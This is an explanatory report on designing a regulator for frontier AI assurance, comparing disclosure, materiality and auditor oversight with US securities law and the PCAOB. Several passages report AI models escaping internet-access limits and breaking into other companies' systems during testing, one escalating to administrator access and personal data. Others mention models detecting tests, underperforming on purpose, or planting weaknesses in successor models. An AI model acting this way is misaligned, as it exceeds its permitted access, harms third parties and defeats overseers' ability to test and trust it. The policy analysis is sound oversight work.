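# Designing a Regulator for AI Assurance: Disclosure, Material Risk, Accredited Auditors and Limits on Deployment

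## What a regulator of AI assurance has to do

AI assurance is evidence from checking whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated claims or standards. It is for people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, investors, ministers and the public. Company accounts, medicines and aircraft have had similar assurance for decades, but assurance for the most capable AI models is new and patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, reported that in early 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules.

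The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), divided AI assurance into an information problem and a communication problem. The first is gathering reliable evidence about whether a system deserves trust, and the second is getting that evidence, in a usable form, to the people deciding whether to trust it. Developers are best placed to do both jobs, but they have reasons not to do them very well.

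The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Laws usually identify them by computing power used, revenue or spending. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define the frontier by performance, and include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, these companies know far more about their models than anyone outside. They hold the test results, training records and incident reports, and some use models in-house that are more capable than any available to the public.

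Developers also gain from sounding safe, which can cause problems even when nobody lies. A reassuring claim helps to sell a model to a hospital or a ministry, while a developer that delays for further testing can lose the market to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people who never bought it. Brundage and colleagues add a problem of adverse selection, because buyers cannot tell a careful developer that pays for safety work from a careless one that makes the same claim for less. Inside the company, a launch date puts pressure on the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early.

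By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to scrutinise frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone still has to decide what the outsiders may see, what standards they should measure it against, and what happens if a model fails.

### Four tasks that depend on each other

A regulator of AI assurance would have four tasks: requiring disclosure, defining material risk, accrediting and supervising auditors, and limiting deployment.

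Disclosure means developers publish, or hand over in confidence, the facts that outsiders need. The main disclosure document is the safety framework, a developer's written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. For instance, a developer promises to tighten security, control who can use a model and add live monitoring if tests show that the model could meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon. Several jurisdictions now require frontier developers to publish or file such documents.

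A published framework is still only the developer's word, and a developer can mislead readers without writing anything false by changing the framework and not saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether a reader of the developer's own announcement or changelog would learn of each material change. For 64% of these changes, the reader would learn nothing or only that something in that area had changed. The figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes traced weakened or removed a commitment, and weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human to check it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, although Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes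 out of the fully silent group.

Someone has to check what developers disclose, and they need a standard to check it against. A regulator can set one by defining material risk, meaning a risk large or likely enough to trigger a legal duty such as disclosure, an audit or a halt. Without a threshold, developers required to disclose "risks" will either report too many to be useful or report only the ones they choose. Frontier AI laws mostly concern catastrophic risk, which they often define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers' own thresholds tend to be looser. In OpenAI's framework, a capability is "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds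 used in aviation and nuclear power. When a threshold is defined only in words, two honest auditors could classify the same model differently.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises evaluators to decide before running a test what result would worry them. Otherwise the developer can see the score first and then decide it is acceptable.

Accreditation, the third task, is official recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. Customers who cannot judge a model need this because they can hardly judge its auditor either. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, held in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that AI audits would require criteria for the auditor as well as for the audit.

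The regulator also needs the power to act on an audit's findings. It might delay a release, limit a model to certain users, require extra safeguards or order a withdrawal. If it can do none of these, the audit produces only a recommendation, which the developer may be under competitive pressure to ignore. The power to restrict depends on the other three tasks. To withdraw a product from millions of users, the regulator will have to point to a risk it defined beforehand and to evidence from an independent source. It also has to know that the model exists, and disclosure may be the only way it learns about models used only in-house.

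### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen complains, so a company can describe a modest test as if it were a full audit. To see how the terms differ, suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

An evaluation tests what the model can or will do. Specialists might ask it several hundred questions about growing and handling a pathogen, or give laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without. The resulting measurement may be good and still not support the announcement. For example, the testers may have used an earlier version of the model, or left its refusals on and so missed answers the model could have given.

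In an audit, an independent auditor examines the company's claims, systems and practices against set criteria and reports an opinion. The auditor here would confirm that the model tested was the model released (Brundage and colleagues call checking a single fact like this verification). It would rerun some of the tests, read the records of who approved the release, and compare the results with the threshold in the developer's framework. It might well conclude only that, on a given date and with the safeguards on, the model gave novices no measurable help with a particular set of steps, which is a narrower claim than the one in the announcement.

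The developer may not even want to defend the stronger claim. In 2025 several companies said they could not rule out that their new models had a dangerous level of capability, and added safeguards as a precaution. The auditor then has to check whether the safeguards work rather than what the model knows, which requires different tests and different people.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a published standard. A hospital could rely on a certificate without reading the audit behind it. But the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that certifying AI assurance processes now could imply a consensus about good practice that does not exist, and make it harder for firms to update their methods.

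Accreditation assesses the auditor rather than the model. An accrediting body would check whether the audit firm employs people who understand pathogens, whether its staff own shares in the developer, and whether it would reach the same opinion if it repeated an audit. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called this "checking the checkers". Accreditation can be introduced too early. The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms in 2025 and decided the market was not yet mature enough, partly because the firms' services differed so much that general requirements would be hard to write. It chose to start with a professional code and a list of the skills auditors need.

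### Use inside the company and outside it

Deployment means putting a model into use. External deployment is release to customers or the public. Internal deployment is use within the developer's own organization, where staff increasingly rely on their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

A rule about internal deployment needs a more careful definition than this, and there are two in the literature. The usual one covers systems available only to the organisation that built them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that it leaves out a model on public sale that also does sensitive work in-house. They define internal deployment by the task, and include any model that a developer uses for work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core infrastructure.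 Under the usual definition, a reporting rule for internal models would stop applying to a model on the day of its release, even if the model went on editing the code that trains its successor.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model used inside a developer could plant weaknesses in code or poison a later model's training data. Outsiders can buy and test the public product, but they see internal use only as far as the developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what their internal models can do, what they are used for, how closely they are supervised, which safeguards apply, and who may use them. The public would get summaries, while regulators and auditors would get the sensitive detail.

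AI differs from most products that regulators inspect. A car changes little after inspection, and it does its harm after sale. AI developers keep changing a model's instructions, filters and connected tools after release, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues estimate. AI can also do harm before release. In 2026, OpenAI models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). AI tests are also immature. Test questions leak into training data, and some models can tell when they are being tested or perform below their ability.

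### The choices every design must make

Anyone designing a scheme to check an industry's claims has to decide who sets the standard, who does the checking, who pays for it, what the public sees, and who can order a halt. Securities regulators, drug agencies and aviation authorities have answered these questions very differently.

The standard could come from the developer itself, an industry body, a regulator or a legislature. Along that list, knowledge of the technology decreases and independence from the industry increases. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, as companies learn to satisfy the measure without reducing the risk, while loose standards let a company shop for a favorable opinion. Standards bodies also tend to revise their texts over years, while AI capabilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals, letting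 the detailed practices evolve, and having a non-profit body write standards that the government gives final approval. This division is sensible on paper, but it is less clear how often a government would reject the standards, since it would depend on experts close to the industry to explain them.

The developer has the best access to its own systems but is the least independent assessor. NTIA considered self-assessment a useful starting point but noted that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Governments have the authority to assess systems but struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest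 in who does the auditing, though the point about government hiring holds regardless.

An auditor can find only what their access allows. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size.

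- In estimating whether a model's predictions differed between two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's insides.
- In catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input, the inside view was decisive.
- In detecting lies by four large language models, a view of one internal layer brought most of the benefit.

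The first two experiments used small, purpose-built models, so the figures may not carry over to frontier systems. The pattern is still a problem for a regulator, because developers have offered outside testers mostly the external view, which was the weak one in the experiment where the developer was cheating. A few developers have begun to let assessors work inside their offices, which could narrow the gap.

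How reliable a clean audit opinion is also depends on the auditor's access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends some weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company provides, which is enough to catch mistakes but probably not fraud. Only the upper two levels are meant to address deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet.

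The company under audit usually pays the auditor. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result is easy to write but does not go far enough, because the auditor still hopes for next year's contract or continued access. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor might exceed that limit with its first client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways of paying auditors before the auditing business grows much larger.

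Public disclosure is a compromise between candour and scrutiny. Business groups told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would look less hard for problems. Other reasons to withhold material are to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping someone defeat a safeguard. A common proposal gives the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator, and a summary to everyone else. It then matters a great deal who controls the summary. Charnock and colleagues, writing about assessors inside the labs, would give the developer a narrow right to redact and have the assessor state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Zhu makes a less demanding proposal, that a developer revising its framework should list each change as well as explain its reasons.

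The remaining power is to halt a model. An assessor who finds something alarming might have no formal route for reporting it, or might take it to a senior safety executive, the board or a government body. Only the government body is outside the company, and Charnock and colleagues would turn to it when the company's own channels have failed to resolve a serious concern. A law that lets an official halt a model must also specify whether the official acts before or after release, and whether the model stays in use during a dispute. Most importantly, it must specify whether the developer has to prove the model safe or the regulator has to prove it dangerous. With current test methods, either might often be unable to do so.

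## Mandatory disclosure and material risk in US securities law

Since the 1930s, companies that sell shares to the American public have had to tell investors what might go wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces this requirement, does not decide whether a company is worth investing in, so a company may sell shares in a hopeless business as long as it describes the business truthfully. Securities law provides decades of experience with two of the regulator's four tasks, requiring disclosure and defining material risk.

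### What companies must disclose

Congress passed the two main statutes after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares. Before first selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its chief risks. If SEC staff comment on gaps, the company files amendments.

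The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and governs companies' ongoing reporting. Companies file an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter report each quarter. They must also file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain major events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to *Securities Alert*, a summary of the agency's plans by the law firm GableGotwals.

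Liability gives companies a reason to tell the truth. Under section 11 of the 1933 Act, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove intent. The company has almost no defence, while its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks a strong motive to check what the company tells them.

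Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the 1934 Act, applies to any sale of securities, including shares in private companies. Investors suing under it must prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness. The rule does not cover pure silence, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), but it does cover half-truths. If an AI developer's model fails one of ten safety tests, the developer does not break the rule by saying nothing about the tests, but it may break it by announcing only that the model did well on nine.

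Developers often phrase safety claims as beliefs. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case under section 11, the Supreme Court explained when a statement of belief can mislead investors. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, and sincerely thinks so, has not lied if that belief is wrong. But the statement can still be misleading if the company never consulted a lawyer and investors would assume that it had. By the same reasoning, "we believe this model is safe" could mislead investors if the developer had hardly tested the model.

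### When a fact is material

All of these duties depend on the word "material", which the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the proxy statement left out signs of National's control over the company. A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

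This definition works well for events that have already happened, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with one that might happen. Basic Inc. had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was talking to the company that later bought it. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued because they had missed the higher merger price. The Court refused to name a stage at which merger talks become material and required courts to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

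Take a company worth $10 billion that faces two risks. The first is a 2% chance of losing a tenth of its value, or $1 billion. The second is a 50% chance of having to pay a $1 million fine. Multiplying probability by loss gives:

- 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, or 0.2% of the company's value
- 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000, or 0.005% of its value

The expected loss from the unlikely event is 40 times that from the likely fine, which would be trivial even if it were certain. This calculation only ranks the risks, and the Court did not say how large the product of probability and magnitude must be for a risk to be material. An expected loss of 0.2% is smaller than the ordinary daily movement of many shares, but many investors would still want to know about a one-in-fifty chance of losing a tenth of the company's value.

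Accountants had long used simpler tests, such as treating an error of less than 5% of profit as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), SEC staff accepted 5% as a first step but rejected relying on it alone, because a small error can hide something important. Suppose analysts expect a profit of $1.00 a share, and a company that earned 99 cents books an extra cent. The error is about 1%, but it conceals a missed target. Other small errors can turn a loss into a profit, raise managers' bonuses or cover up an illegal payment. With a fixed percentage, managers would also have known exactly how much they could safely misstate.

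The Supreme Court rejected another numerical test for materiality in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Doctors had reported that some users of Matrixx's cold remedy lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were not material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, and investors know this. An AI developer could not easily dismiss a handful of incidents as immaterial on those grounds either.

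Flexible tests like these work well in lawsuits, where a judge decides years later and can see the documents. But an AI developer has to know before release whether it must report a risk or stop. That is one reason AI laws tend to set thresholds in advance, in deaths or dollars, despite the problem SEC staff saw with the 5% rule.

### Four business days to report a cyber attack

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on cyber attacks that an AI incident rule might resemble. A company that suffers a material cyber incident must file a Form 8-K within four business days, describing the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The four days run from when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the break-in. If a company finds an intruder on Monday the 1st and concludes on Thursday the 11th that the incident is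 material, its report is due on Wednesday the 17th.

The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US Attorney General can also postpone a report, initially for up to 30 days, if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

In November 2023, before the SEC's rule on disclosing material cybersecurity incidents had taken effect, a ransomware gang used it against one of its victims by complaining to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to report the gang's attack. Some companies also over-reported, filing under the new heading before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

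The rule was still in force in April 2026, but its future was doubtful. That month, five financial trade associations that had petitioned against it in May 2025 wrote again to urge the SEC to rescind it or narrow it sharply, as Gharia (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. SEC chair Paul Atkins had already signalled doubts that the rule was useful or necessary, according to the law firm Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025). He has since ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the non-financial content of filings. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he cited *TSC* on the danger of burying shareholders in immaterial information.

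A four-day deadline would also be practical for AI incidents, but it would need a different starting point. If the four days begin only when a developer concludes that an incident is serious, the developer has a reason to delay that conclusion. A regulator could instead count from the discovery of the incident and accept a short, incomplete first report.

### Does mandatory disclosure work?

For decades the best-known studies found little benefit from mandatory disclosure. George Stigler, in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), compared new shares sold in the 1920s with those sold after the Second World War. Relative to the market, buyers did about equally badly in both periods, though results varied less in the later one. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman found errors in Stigler's data and read the corrected figures as favourable to the SEC. The economy had also changed so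 much between the two periods that the comparison was weak evidence of one statute's effect.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) had a better design. It compared the many New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act with those that the Act forced to do so. If the law had given investors valuable information, the two groups' shares should have behaved differently. Benston found no notable difference. But sales were only one item among many, and the Act imposed other duties on both groups, so the study could have missed much of the law's effect.

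*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) uses a cleaner comparison. Until 1964 the main reporting duties applied only to companies listed on an exchange. Congress then extended them to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers. Little changed for the listed companies, so they could serve as a control group. Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, the most affected companies' shares beat those of comparable listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%. The same companies gained about 3.5% more in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

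These large effects are probably the best evidence that investors value mandatory disclosure. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much was a transfer from insiders, who could no longer exploit shareholders so easily. The amendments also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so disclosure may not account for the whole gain.

Disclosure requirements can also drive companies out of a market. In 1999 the SEC began to require regular reports from companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small firms. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost pushed many of the smallest companies off that market and into a less regulated one. Shares in the companies that stayed and complied became easier to trade.

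All of this evidence concerns benefits to shareholders, but for AI it matters more whether disclosure to investors can protect other people. The most relevant study is about mines. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to include their safety records in those reports, although the same records were already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Putting already public information in front of investors seems to have made managers more careful. However, mine accidents happen often enough to count, and inspectors record them in a standard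 form. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so AI developers would have to report near misses and test results instead.

### Limits on what the government can make a company say

In the same 2010 statute, the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress also tried to get manufacturers to trace their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves from mining. The SEC's rule required some companies to state, in a report and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule in court.

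In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down that statement as a violation of the First Amendment, which also protects the right not to speak. The government has considerable freedom to make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as the terms of an offer. The majority held that this leniency did not apply because, in its view, the statement made companies confess to moral responsibility for a war. The court reheard the case in 2015 and reached the same result by two votes to one. The dissenting judge considered the statement accurate, with a defined meaning that any company was free to explain. The court left the duty to investigate and report in place.

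A regulator could therefore probably require a developer to report how many incidents it had, which tests it ran and what the scores were. An order to label its own model "not found to be safe" would be much easier to challenge. Safety frameworks also contain many judgements that fall between these two, such as what counts as an unacceptable risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court held that a California law probably violated the Constitution by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. AI developers could argue that requiring them to give an opinion on catastrophic risk is similar. The government could answer that a developer's safety practices are facts about a product, not a position in a political dispute.

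### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. It listed on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section was 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

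Anthropic's disclosures included incidents that would interest a safety regulator. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. The company had a legal reason to give specifics. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, an appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened.

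Anthropic also described risks from its internal use of its models, which write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

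In an amendment a week later, Anthropic disclosed that it now expected it might "imminently" meet the threshold in its own safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Securities law thus gave the public advance notice that a frontier developer was close to one of its own safety thresholds, at a time when the company had billions of dollars at stake on the accuracy of its filing.

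Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Mills called it unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The length of the risk section does not show that it was frank, because warnings are easy to write and protect a company from lawsuits. Companies do not have to attach probabilities to their risk factors. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even at 10%, a total loss would weigh 50 times as much as the 2% risk in the example above.

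### Investors and everyone else

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing covered risks to the company's shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it treated harms to other people only as possible costs to the company. Safety precautions can also be disclosed as a risk. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, and that such measures could slow it relative to competitors.

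Chakravorti wants Anthropic to supplement its prospectus with a "Public Risk Statement" that covers costs to third parties. Chakravorti's examples of what the prospectus missed, including a person in the Netherlands a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, come from other organisations' systems, so they do not show that Anthropic hid anything. But Chakravorti is right that the prospectus leaves out costs to third parties, and simple arithmetic shows how large the gap could be.

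Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $5 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million, a fiftieth of the expected harm. Insurance might not cover the difference. Anthropic itself warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

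The size of the company also distorts the test. Damage of $1 billion, a common threshold in frontier AI laws, would be a tenth of the value of a $10 billion developer and obviously material, but only about 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion technology group. A more valuable company can therefore do more harm before it has to tell its investors. A regulator could keep the wording of *TSC* but require developers to disclose what a reasonable person exposed to the risk, rather than a reasonable investor, would consider important.

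The SEC would struggle to make that change by itself. In March 2024 it adopted climate-related disclosure rules, which never took effect. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind them all, as the law firm Cooley reported in *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). One of its reasons was that the rules exceeded its statutory powers, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The mine-safety and conflict-minerals rules had firmer legal support because Congress had specifically ordered them. AI disclosure meant to benefit the public would probably need a specific order from Congress too.

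A new statute could also reach developers that sell no shares to the public. OpenAI paused its plans for a stock offering in September 2026, as Barmann reported in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (2026). While OpenAI stays private, it can avoid most of the reporting that Anthropic now faces, though Rule 10b-5 still applies when it sells shares to private investors.

Somebody would then have to check what the developers report. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that disclosure works only if the agency has the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information. The SEC does not promise to verify what companies disclose, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.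 An independent accountant has to audit the annual accounts in the prospectus, but no audit is required for the pages about safety.

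## How the United States supervises financial auditors

Since the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to hire an independent accountant to audit their annual accounts. These accountants largely supervised themselves until 2002, when a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), took over their supervision under the authority of the SEC. The PCAOB is the obvious model for accrediting and supervising AI auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a "PCAOB-style" body for AI with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

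### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Enron, a Houston energy company, used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose much more than the audit fee if it was strict.

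Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Employees of its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron papers while the SEC was starting to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Ten days later WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses as investments. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

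The profession's own checks had caught none of this. Large audit firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and tightened the rules on auditors' independence.

### How the PCAOB works

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, exactly two of whom must be certified public accountants, and approves its budget and standards. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, it can also remove members at will. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee, which in 2026 raises $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). Audit firms pay little, whereas the brokers' regulator, FINRA, is funded mainly by fees from the brokers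 it oversees.

An audit firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a public company. To register, it must list its clients and fees, describe its quality controls and disclose legal proceedings against it. These requirements are easy to meet, and many firms seem to register mainly for the credential. Of 1,444 registered firms, 863 did no audits of the kind the PCAOB oversees (CAalley, *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits*, 2026). The PCAOB has considered a rule against misleading statements about registration. In November 2026 it revoked 97 firms' registrations, its largest mass revocation ever (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, 2026). An AI regulator that published a list of accredited auditors would also need to remove inactive ones, or customers might take a place on the list as proof of experience.

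The PCAOB also writes the standards for audits, subject to SEC approval, and the process is slow. Its new standard on quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, more than six years after the board first consulted on it. The SEC approved the last amendments only that November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

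Most of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits by one large firm. Inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random, and 4 for a team studying current problems such as the use of offshore centres for audit work. They read only part of each audit file, usually the hardest part. They could see the auditor's records and the client's published information, but had no direct access to the client's managers or books.

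The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. After the board issues the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review any finding. Part I of the report, which is public, covers audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion, other breaches of the standards, and breaches of the independence rules. It identifies each client only by a letter and an industry, so investors cannot tell whether the board found problems in their own company's audit.

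Part II criticises the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors. By law the PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published withheld parts of two reports because of such failures. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, and secrecy may make them more candid with inspectors. However, the public may never learn about a serious weakness if the firm corrects it within the 12 months.

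The PCAOB can punish worse conduct by fining a firm, barring an individual from auditing public companies or revoking a registration. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Disciplinary cases stay confidential until they end, so a firm can keep winning clients while it contests a case.

### Keeping auditors independent

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to remove the temptations that Andersen had faced at Enron. It bars an audit firm from selling its audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management or recruitment services, investment banking, or legal services. The reasoning is that an auditor should not check its own work, act as the client's manager, or argue the client's case. The firm may still sell a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

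The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave that client's audit after five years, but the firm itself may stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. The PCAOB dropped a similar idea after heavy opposition from companies and Congress. A member of the audit team must also wait a year before becoming the client's chief executive or taking one of its top finance jobs.

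The audit committee, a group of directors with no other ties to the company, hires the auditor, sets its fee and hears its disagreements with management. The executives whose figures are being audited therefore do not choose the auditor or set its fee. But the company still pays the auditor, and experiments in other kinds of auditing suggest that who pays affects what auditors report.

Most of these rules would transfer easily to AI. A firm that designs a developer's safeguards should not then certify them, and a committee of independent directors could hire the safety auditor. Brundage and colleagues would go further on job changes, requiring waiting periods for moves from developer to auditor as well as from auditor to developer. Such a rule would make it hard to hire auditors in a field where few people have the skills and most of them work for developers.

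### What the inspection results mean

The best-known measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. In an audit of a seller of everyday consumer goods, for example, Deloitte tested too small a sample of revenue at one business unit and no controls over the accuracy of certain prices.

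An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Inspectors found no incorrect opinion in any of the three deficient Deloitte audits. An audit with a clean result may still have flaws, since inspectors read only parts of it. The figures also overstate the deficiency rate across all audits if risky audits fail more often, which seems likely. In 2024 and 2025, every deficient Deloitte audit came from the risk-based group and none from the 24 chosen at random. But the random sample was small enough that, if one in ten of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, there would still be an 8% chance of finding none in it.

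Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
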